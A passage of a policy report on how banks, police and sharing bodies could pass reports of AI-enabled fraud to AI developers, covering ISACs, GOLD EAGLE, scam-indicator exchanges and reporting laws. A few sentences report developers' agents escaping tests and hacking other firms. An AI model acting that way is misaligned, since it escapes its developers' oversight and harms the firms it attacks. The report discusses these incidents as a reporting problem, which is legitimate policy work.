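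Exercises like these can help even if the scenario has nothing to do with fraud, because participants learn whom to call. OpenAI had no such contact at Canada's national police force after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. An American bank and an AI company that had spent a day in the same exercise would at least know how to reach each other. There seem to be no public figures on how many real incidents organisations have reported using the playbook, or on what developers did afterwards.

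### The AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to deal with AI-related threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector such as water or finance.

The plan was meant to spread AI-security threat information across critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about new phishing attacks, malware or flaws in AI models. Most of the information would then flow away from the AI companies. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes a more balanced channel, which both agencies and companies would use to send threat intelligence and incident reports "tied to AI systems". A bank could benefit from such a channel if a voice generator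 used by a criminal counted as an AI system.

In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo with several options was circulating in the government, but he had no timeline. He wanted to avoid copying what private companies already did, and to get the center right so that the industry wouldn't later create "a separate, parallel group". The Frontier Model Forum was arguably already such a group, since its members had been sharing information for almost a year.

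As of early December 2026, the AI-ISAC still doesn't appear to have opened. One likely reason is the state of CISA, which was supposed to help build it. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes one source who described the agency as "at the table, not in the game" and another who said in May that it was short of resources and leadership.

In October, President Trump announced a separate task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller (2026), *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to do its work. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets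 to work*).

CISA has had no visible role in the task force. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. This is the closest the US government has come to requesting this information from the organizations likely to have it. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that the task force has subcommittees on incident reporting, law enforcement and working with infrastructure operators, but hasn't adopted any rule.

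The task force is also working on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. This work follows several cases in which AI companies' own agents escaped from tests and attacked other systems, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The government has good reason to want prompt reports of such incidents, but these reports would go from developers to the government. Getting the banks' reports to developers would require a separate arrangement.

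### Whether AI needs its own center

IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's ISAC, opposes creating an AI-ISAC. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or customised malware, which attackers also use. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and help them decide which to deal with first. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI-related threats, which other ISACs also follow. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI-enabled attacks through existing channels.

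This argument is strong when the recipients are the people under attack. A bank's fraud team needs to know that criminals are imitating company owners and how to stop the payments. It can usually protect its customers without knowing which software made the fake voice. A warning from a center that understands banking will probably be more useful to it than one from an AI center.

The argument is weaker when the report should go to an AI developer. A legitimate company usually hosts the model or voice generator a criminal uses, and it can close the criminal's account. Existing ISACs therefore need a way to reach that company. They don't need one for most other criminal tools, because phishing has no manufacturer and the people who sell malware to criminals won't respond to complaints.

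A central body could simplify this. If 20 ISACs each wanted a working relationship with 10 AI developers, they would need 200 separate arrangements. If each ISAC and developer dealt only with the central body, they would need 30. Small developers would benefit most, because they can't send someone to 20 meetings. But every report would pass through another organisation, which might delay it, remove a crucial detail or decide that it wasn't important.

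Others want a dedicated center for reasons that have little to do with fraud. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an "AI threat fusion center", starting from Anthropic's decision to slow the release of Mythos 5 because of the model's potential for cyberattacks. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August 2026 report that recommended the US designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. This would answer the objection that ISACs serve sectors, not tools. However, the report aimed to protect models and data centers, so the resulting center could work only on attacks against AI companies and ignore crimes committed with their products.

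Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, is between the two sides. He told CyberScoop that some existing channels could probably be duplicated for AI threats, but that policymakers still had much to learn. He said that "phishing is still phishing" might hold true when criminals use AI, or that AI-enabled phishing might be fundamentally different.

The cheapest way to find out whether a new center is needed would be to start with the existing ISACs. Each could keep a list of contacts at the main AI companies and ask on its reporting form which AI product the attacker seemed to use and what the evidence is. The case for a new center would be much stronger if the companies received hundreds of useful reports and struggled to deal with so many senders, but weaker if the reports rarely identified a product, because the center would then have little to pass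 on.

### GOLD EAGLE

While the AI-ISAC stalled, the US government set up a separate AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch on July 14. The Treasury manages it, and CISA and the defense department contribute. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as bringing together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information.

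The information they share is about flaws in software. AI models have become very good at finding these flaws, so software makers may receive far more reports than they can handle, and criminals can find the same flaws with similar tools. Based on K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) and CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the process works roughly like this:

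1. Someone uses an AI model, such as Anthropic's Mythos, to search software for flaws.
2. GOLD EAGLE collects the resulting reports, removes duplicates and decides which flaws are most urgent.
3. It sends selected reports to VINCE, an online platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.
4. The software's maker works with the coordinators there to fix the flaw and release a patch.

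A report of this kind differs from a report about how a criminal used a model, even when both come from the same attack. In the clinic example, GOLD EAGLE would want to know the name and version of the booking software and how the flaw works. Once the maker released a patch, every clinic with that software could protect itself. But the criminal would still have an account with the chatbot's developer and could immediately start looking for another flaw.

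To close the account, the developer would need to know when the attack happened and preferably have an access token or some of the code the model wrote. Fixing the booking software requires none of this, so a person reporting the flaw has no reason to include it. Many reports to GOLD EAGLE won't involve a criminal, because a friendly researcher found the flaw first.

The White House says GOLD EAGLE will provide "threat and remediation information", which is slightly broader than a list of flaws, but this information is for people defending their networks. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* summarises the tasks in the president's order as coordinating scans, confirming flaws, and arranging and distributing patches, and the list doesn't include changing an AI model's safeguards.

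GOLD EAGLE could become useful for reporting misuse because it connects AI developers with both banks and the Treasury. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives banks' deepfake reports, could tell the developers about trends without revealing any bank's customers. Nothing in the announcement suggests that FinCEN plans to do so. By late July, the administration had not published guidance on how companies could take part or what would happen to information they submitted.

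OpenAI has a similar arrangement with state and local governments. On September 3 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot in which members of its Multi-State ISAC use OpenAI's technology to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Participants will produce advice and lessons for others, but the announcement doesn't describe a way for them to report attackers who use ChatGPT. Adding one would be easy, since a city security team that already talks to OpenAI every week could report a suspicious token in the same call.

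### Banks and the Global Signal Exchange

Banks exchange threat information through FS-ISAC, the financial sector's ISAC. FS-ISAC could plausibly recognise a new kind of voice-cloning scam sooner than any one bank, because the same scam might appear at a dozen members in a week. But it serves financial firms, so a voice-AI company would normally hear about the scam only if FS-ISAC or one of the banks decided to tell it.

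ISACs could also pass the warning to one another. IT-ISAC says the ISACs share a good deal of threat intelligence through a national council, so a bank's warning could reach technology companies without a new organisation. There doesn't seem to be a public example of such a warning reaching the people who maintain a model's safeguards.

The Global Signal Exchange, a platform for sharing information about scams as they happen, has a more direct connection with AI developers. Google founded it in 2024 with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) and Oxford Information Labs, the British nonprofit that owns it, according to Identity Week's *Microsoft and Meta join the Global Signal Exchange*. Members contribute technical indicators such as web addresses, domains, IP addresses and email addresses. GASA's *The Global Signal Exchange* describes controlled sharing with verified members, which matters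 because a scammer with access could see which of their websites had been noticed.

The exchange held 320 million indicators from 32 providers in July 2025 and has since grown to 1.2 billion, according to IT Brief New Zealand. These totals measure how much information members contribute, not how many scams they stop, since a single gang can create thousands of web addresses in a day.

Police, governments and fraud teams can get information into the exchange. Singapore's Government Technology Agency was the first government agency to join, SecurityInformed reports. The UK fraud-prevention organisation Cifas has also joined. Emily Taylor, a co-founder of the exchange, says Cifas brings intelligence from nearly 800 British organisations, according to Sims in Security Matters magazine. If one of those organisations reports a scammer's email address, a technology company on another continent could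 soon check it against its own accounts.

Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all develop AI models, belong to the exchange. They also run email, advertising or messaging services that scammers use to reach victims, which seems to be the main reason they joined. Google's announcement, *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud* (Storey and Zebarjadi, 2024), came from its trust and safety and account security staff and was mostly about protecting people from online scams. It isn't public whether the people responsible for Gemini also search the exchange for Gemini users.

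They would have good reason to, because a scammer might use the same email address for a fake shop, an advertising account and an AI account. Google's advertising staff could use the address to remove the advertisements, while the Gemini team could use it to find out what the scammer had asked the model to write. Anthropic has already built tools that compare outside indicators with activity on Claude, so this kind of matching is practical. An IP address would be weaker evidence, because many innocent people may share it.

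The most impressive published result comes from an investigation involving the exchange, Google and the UK's National Crime Agency. SecurityBrief UK reports that investigators started with a small batch of data and found links to almost 50,000 accounts and 5,000 cloned bank websites that nobody had previously connected. The accounts were involved in several kinds of fraud, including sending fake invoices and impersonating government officials. Google's cybercrime investigators referred the case to the National Crime Agency, which is working with police in West Africa to pursue suspects.

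The result shows how much investigators can learn by combining indicators from different organisations. But an account may stay open after investigators find a link to it, and the figures cover accounts and websites, not AI safeguards.

A company can also receive a report and do nothing. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes over social media companies' decisions, looked at scam content that platforms had left online after someone reported it. According to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 86% of the content the centre reviewed broke the platforms' own rules. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the rate for all reported content may be lower. Even so, better information sharing won't help much if the recipient lacks the staff to act on it.

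### OpenAI and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance

OpenAI joined GASA in December 2025, and unlike Google, Microsoft and Meta, it joined mainly as a model developer. The alliance includes police, governments, phone companies and consumer protection agencies. Will McCants, OpenAI's head of intelligence and investigations, spoke for the company in the announcement, which suggests that what OpenAI learns through the alliance could reach the people who ban accounts.

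The announcement commits OpenAI to contributing to research, an advisory board and cooperation between industries. These activities are well suited to sharing reports of trends. A police officer at a meeting could report that romance scammers now send AI-generated medical bills, and OpenAI's investigators could search for users who generate such bills. The announcement includes nothing about exchanging details of particular offenders.

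Those details may come through Scam.org, a website that the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) launched with OpenAI and other partners. People can use it to check suspicious messages and websites. GASA also planned to let people report scams there and to send the reports to the Global Signal Exchange, which Scam.org has since joined.

This could bring in many victims who never go to the police. In a GASA survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets, 9% had lost money to a scam in the past year, but only 3% had reported one to the authorities. Someone who wouldn't spend an hour on a police form might paste a suspicious message into a website that gives an immediate answer.

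The site could also collect evidence that the exchange lacks, such as a victim's whole conversation with a scammer and any suspicious images or recordings. This would help a developer much more than a web address, but the site would need the victim's permission to pass it on. It isn't public whether OpenAI receives any reports from Scam.org or has access to the exchange.

Most similar systems don't share information across borders. A study by Nick Maxwell of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, examined 37 platforms that analyse fraud data from several organisations. According to IT Brief New Zealand, most focused on their own country, although 91% of anti-fraud leaders considered sharing across borders essential. This national focus is a particular problem for AI-enabled fraud, where the victim might be in Manchester, the scammer in Cambodia and the AI company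 in San Francisco.

The table shows who takes part in each body and whether a report from police or a fraud team could get in:

| Body | Who takes part | What they share | Direction | Can police or fraud reports enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | Jailbreaks, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Between members | Only through a member, and only if the information fits a category |
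| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Companies, US agencies, foreign partners | Cyber incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems | To CISA, then to partners | Cyberattacks yes; ordinary fraud apparently not |
| AI-ISAC | Not yet open | AI-security threats to critical infrastructure | Probably both ways between AI companies and government | Undecided |
| GOLD EAGLE | US agencies, infrastructure operators, open-source groups, AI developers | Flaws in software | From finders to software makers | Only if the report describes a software flaw |
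| Multi-State ISAC pilot | State and local governments, infrastructure operators, OpenAI | AI tools and lessons for defenders | Mostly from OpenAI to defenders | No channel announced |
| IT-ISAC | Information technology companies | Threats to members, including AI-related ones | Between members, other ISACs and government | Possibly, through another ISAC or government |
| FS-ISAC | Financial firms | Threats to the financial sector | Between members | Bank reports yes, but with no public route to AI developers |
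| Global Signal Exchange | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Cifas, Singapore's GovTech and others | Web addresses, domains, IP addresses, email addresses | Between verified members | Yes |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | Police, governments and companies, including OpenAI | Research and advice; public reports through Scam.org | Between members, and from the public to the exchange | Yes, mainly as general knowledge |

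## Laws that require reports and laws that restrict them

None of the sharing bodies can make a bank or a police force share information with an AI developer. A law could, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws that require reports about serious AI incidents. But almost all of those reports go from developers to governments, and an ordinary fraud would rarely be serious enough to require one. Other laws limit what banks and police may pass on, though they allow more sharing than a cautious bank might assume.

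### Who has to report

As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The duties looked like this in early December:

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Rules for most standalone high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
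| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | The state | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |

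The EU classifies AI systems as high-risk based on what they are for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores credit or identifies people by their faces. It doesn't list chatbots that scammers use to write love letters. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has also delayed the main rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the reform mostly gave the EU more time.

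Article 55 matters more here because it covers models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, sets specific deadlines for "without undue delay". A company has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

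The disputes so far have been about the companies' own AI agents, not about criminals. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews reporting that in October 2026 the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems, and noted that the act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

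### Whether an ordinary fraud counts

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fraud would have to count as serious harm to property. The invented bookkeeper's firm lost $48,000, which could ruin a small business, but the act sets no minimum loss. It would be hard to argue that the voice generator malfunctioned, since it did what the customer asked. A small voice company's model is also unlikely to be powerful enough for Article 55 to apply.

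The case of the Poipet scammers, who used ChatGPT, is less clear. If their victims' losses totaled several million dollars, a regulator might well call that serious harm to property. But OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. A developer can hardly report harm it doesn't know about, so its duty to tell the government may depend on the police or a bank first informing it of the harm.

The reporting deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so a tip from the police could create a legal duty. This might make some developers reluctant to set up an inbox for tips.

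The harm from AI-enabled crime falls far below California's reporting threshold. SB 53 covers catastrophic harm, certain thefts of a model's files, and models that escape or deceive their developers. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. Theft and extortion on that scale count, but only if a model commits them without meaningful human oversight. Even if one such model had caused all $893 million of the AI-related losses in IC3's 2025 figures, the total would have been too small. Mengesha and colleagues write that New York's law is similarly narrow.

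### Whether anyone has to tell the developer

Article 26 of the EU AI Act contains the one clear duty to inform a developer, but it doesn't cover criminals' use of AI. An organisation that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the authorities. A bank whose credit-scoring software causes serious harm will have to tell the company that supplied it. The bank has no such duty when a criminal uses a chatbot against its customers, because the bank isn't the one using the chatbot. Police forces that use high-risk systems have the duty too, but they can leave out sensitive operational data.

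The code of practice lists police and media reports among the sources in which a developer can look for incidents, and it encourages developers to make reporting easier for users and other outsiders. These provisions are addressed to developers and don't call on police or anyone else to report incidents to them.

US law comes no closer to requiring that reports reach AI developers. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain organisations to report cyberattacks and ransom payments to the government, not to AI developers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires federal agencies to have procedures for sharing threat information with companies. It doesn't oblige an agency to warn any particular company, and a company that shares information gains no right to receive any, as the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting,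 analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* makes explicit.

### Why banks keep their reports secret

A US bank that files a suspicious activity report can't tell anyone involved in the transaction. FinCEN's rules also make the report confidential, along with any information that would reveal that it exists. A bank employee who deliberately breaks the rule risks a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. The secrecy keeps suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence, and it protects people whom a bank suspected wrongly. Officials who receive the reports must also keep them confidential, with exceptions for their official duties, so FinCEN can't simply forward them to an AI company.

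However, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects banks and other financial institutions from lawsuits when they share information with one another about suspected terrorist financing or money laundering, which can include laundering the proceeds of fraud. They have to register with FinCEN first, and they still can't share the suspicious activity reports themselves.

AI developers can't take part in this exchange because it is open only to financial institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programs and to associations of those institutions. Participants may use the information only to look for and report money laundering, decide whether to keep an account or allow a transaction, or meet their other legal duties in this area. They can't use it to retrain a classifier, so admitting OpenAI as a member would achieve little unless FinCEN also changed the permitted uses.

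### A bank with a chatbot account in its files

Suppose a widower sends $62,000 to a woman he met online. She then accidentally sends him a screenshot of a chatbot window that shows a half-written love letter and the account's email address. He takes the screenshot to his bank, and an analyst copies the address into a suspicious activity report.

The analyst would like to tell the chatbot's developer. Under US law, her options are roughly these:

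| Information | Can she send it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The report, or a passage from it | No | It is confidential |
| "We have reported this user to FinCEN" | No | It reveals that a report exists |
| The screenshot, the email address and the date | Probably | These are underlying facts, which the secrecy rule doesn't cover |
| The widower's name and account number | Only with good reason | Financial privacy law has an exception for preventing fraud, but the developer doesn't need them |
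| Details from another bank under section 314(b) | No | Passing them to an AI company isn't a permitted use |
| News that detectives are investigating | Not without asking them | It could ruin the investigation |

FinCEN's rules specifically allow banks to disclose the facts, transactions and documents on which a report is based, provided that nobody involved in the transaction learns that the bank reported it. The analyst should therefore write her message from the customer's screenshot, without consulting the report. She could write "A customer received this from a suspected scammer on March 3," but she could not begin with "Further to our filing," because that would reveal that the bank had filed a report.

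The bank employee may still decide not to email the chatbot company about the scammer's account. US law protects banks from lawsuits over what they report to the government, and section 314(b) protects what they tell each other, but neither protection covers that email. If the scammer had stolen the account, its real owner could lose access and blame the bank. The only benefit to the bank might be fewer future scams, most of them at other banks. A lawyer could therefore advise her against sending the email without misreading the law.

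The easiest solution is for the widower to send the screenshot to the developer himself. The secrecy rule doesn't bind him, and he doesn't know whether the bank filed anything. The bank could give him a link to the report form and tell him which details to include. This wouldn't work for a victim who is too ashamed to write to anyone, or who still believes in the woman.

### The 2015 Act and its narrow idea of a threat

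The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to address lawyers' objections to sharing threat information. Before it passed, general counsels in almost every industry advised against sharing for fear of lawsuits and antitrust claims. According to Lawfare, this fear inhibited sharing even where the actual risk was doubtful.

Under the act, any company or state or local agency can share a "cyber threat indicator" with any other for a cybersecurity purpose, regardless of other laws. The sender must first remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat, so a victim's name usually has to come out, but an attacker's email address can stay. Courts must dismiss lawsuits against private companies for sharing that follows the rules, and competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. A local police force could use the act to send a host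 an access token found in malware.

The act wouldn't help the widower's bank, though. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information on it, and excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms. The woman who wrote to the widower broke the chatbot's terms and stole $62,000, but she didn't attack anyone's computer.

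Other cases fit the definition well, including phishing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords and the stolen API key that ShinyHunters affiliates used. A deepfake that gets a fraudster past a bank's identity check might also fit, as a way to defeat a security control. The act therefore offers stronger protection for hacking, much of which developers already detect themselves, than for fraud, where they need the most help.

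The act also has a practical channel, the government's Automated Indicator Sharing program, through which participants' computers automatically exchange indicators such as malicious websites. An AI host that joined could check each new indicator against its accounts. Most of the indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), so this would be a rare case of information flowing to companies automatically.

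But Congress keeps letting the act come within days of expiring, and sometimes lets it expire. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12 through the end of January, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. A later extension ran to September 30, 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap bill then moved the date to December 11. As of December 5, Congress didn't appear to have renewed the act again.

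The best chance of a longer renewal is the annual defense bill. The House version would extend the act for 10 years, but the Senate version wouldn't, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to accept the House's extension, partly because AI now lets attackers exploit software flaws quickly. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants a ban on government efforts to restrict speech on social media.

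A lapse would remove the protection without making sharing illegal. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the added risk to fall particularly on sharing between companies (*Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, has not seen "too much change" so far, but he told Roll Call that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Existing partners carry on out of habit, but a bank that has never sent anything to an AI company might wait.

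Daniel also wants Congress to update the act's definitions for AI, although he thinks the current ones could cover much of what AI requires. One gap he cites is distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Covering these attacks would help developers protect their models. To cover a case like the widower's, Congress would have to add fraud committed with an AI system. That is a bigger change, because it would extend a cybersecurity law to crimes in which every computer worked properly.

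### Police files, personal data and competitors

Police are in some ways freer than banks to share information. US federal rules forbid prosecutors and agents from disclosing what happens before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges, and a court can seal a warrant. Much of the rest is up to the investigators. A detective who finds an access token on a seized laptop can often tell the host if the prosecutor agrees. The prosecutor may prefer to wait to avoid alerting the suspect's partners, and a defense lawyer could later ask what else the police told the company.

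In the EU, fraud prevention is a legitimate interest under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a bank can often justify sending a scammer's email address to a developer if this is strictly necessary to prevent fraud. But a private company generally needs specific legal authority to handle data about criminal offences. The bank's lawyer would have to decide whether saying that an address belongs to a suspected scammer counts as such data, and the answer can differ from country to country.

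A separate directive lets European police send personal data directly to a company outside the EU only in individual cases, when it is strictly necessary and going through that country's authorities would be ineffective, for example because it would take too long. A German detective might avoid this restriction by writing to OpenAI's Irish company. None of this applies to a trend report that identifies nobody, so police can tell a company in any country that romance scammers now send AI-generated hospital bills.

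Competition law mostly affects sharing between developers. A police force can tell Anthropic about a scammer without raising any antitrust question, because the two don't compete. Two developers that exchange scammers' email addresses run a small risk. The risk is larger if six developers agree to refuse anyone whom one of them has banned, because an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone can look like a boycott. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption would cover sharing information about hackers, but probably not about romance scammers. Each company can reduce the risk by making its own decision about each account.

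### The case against more sharing

Some people would welcome these legal obstacles, because a tip gives the company a reason to read everything a user has told its chatbot, including details about illnesses, marriages and debts. Tips could also let the police obtain conversations without a warrant. A detective could send a developer a suspect's name, and an employee could then read the suspect's chats and send the worrying ones back as a voluntary referral. American courts can treat a company that searches at the government's request as an agent of the government, which would make the missing warrant a problem. But it may be hard to prove afterwards whether the police asked for the search.

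Mistakes would also spread further. A bank that wrongly suspects a customer can close his account, but if it also sends his email address to five AI companies and each acts on it, he could lose the tools he uses for work. He might never find out why, because the bank can't discuss any report it filed. The person behind a scam account may be a trafficking victim held in a scam compound. Banning the account does her little harm, but giving her name to a hostile police force might do more.

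It would be harder still to design a channel that works for honest police forces and not for repressive ones.

A government could falsely report a journalist as an extortionist and attach her email address. A reply such as "we have closed the account" would endanger her by confirming that she had one. Telling the sender what happened, the last of the eight steps from crime to safeguard, therefore discloses information about the user. A developer could reply only to police forces it trusts. Alternatively, it could send every force the same acknowledgement, which would protect the journalist but tell honest detectives nothing about what happened after their reports.

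Senator Paul's objection is an American version of this worry. He describes his amendment as a way to stop the government from sending the FBI to threaten social media companies. Depending on its wording, the amendment might also make FBI agents hesitate to ask an AI company to close a scammer's account.

The usual reply to privacy concerns is that the most useful signals contain little personal data. This is true of trend reports and malware file fingerprints. An access token identifies an account only to the host that issued it. Experience with indicators is also somewhat reassuring. According to the Congressional Research Service, privacy was one of the main concerns when Congress debated the 2015 Act, and recent inspector general reviews haven't found that anyone shared personal information in violation of it.

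The reply is much stronger for hacking than for fraud. In a romance scam, the evidence is an email address, a phone number, a photograph or months of intimate messages, all of which are personal data about the scammer, the victim or a stranger whose pictures the scammer stole. A reasonable compromise would be to share trends and technical traces freely, send an email address only to the company whose product the offender apparently used, and withhold chats from the police unless they have a warrant or someone's life is in danger.

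### Letting outsiders report

Several existing or proposed systems would accept reports from people outside the developer. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, so the state can learn of incidents that a company has missed or kept quiet about. But the same catastrophic threshold applies, and the reports go to the state rather than to the developer.

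*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what a bank or police force would need. It began by comparing 12 existing systems for reporting problems with AI, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CISA. It found that even experienced AI researchers often didn't know where to send a report, and that recipients don't normally pass reports on to other affected companies. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where, but of these details, most forms collected only the model's name.

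Their answer is a single form with six required questions. It works like this:

1. The reporter answers a few questions that classify the problem.
2. The form shows further questions that depend on those answers.
3. It produces a report in a standard format that a computer can read.
4. The reporter downloads the report, or has the system send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once.

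The form accepts incidents that have already caused harm and flaws that might, so an AI-enabled fraud could qualify. It would remove much of the work of finding out where to send a report. The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CISA and the CERT Coordination Center, but none from a police force or bank.

That omission matters because a fraud report differs from the reports these experts usually handle. A jailbreak report benefits every developer who receives it, but a bank that sends a suspect's email address to five developers may give four of them personal data about somebody who has never used their products. The form also allows anonymous reports, which suits researchers who are nervous about reporting but makes it impossible to tell a detective from a scammer trying to get a rival banned. A version for banks and police would need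 to verify senders, include a place for account details, and send each report to only one developer by default.

Congress could also make some sharing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service lists this as an option for the 2015 Act and mentions security firms, cloud providers, hospitals and banks as possible participants. A mandate would reach organisations that don't want to report, which a better form would not. It could also produce a large number of defensive reports, like Amazon's to NCMEC, and it would not require reports of romance scams as long as the act covers only threats to computers.

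Whoever collects the reports would have to interpret them carefully because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count combines how often people report, how widely they use AI, and how often its use leads to harm. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately. If reports of cloned-voice fraud doubled in a year while the use of voice generators tripled, and people's willingness to report stayed the same, the harm per use would have fallen by a third, and the voice companies' safeguards might be working. If use had stayed flat, the same doubling would be a reason to change the safeguards.
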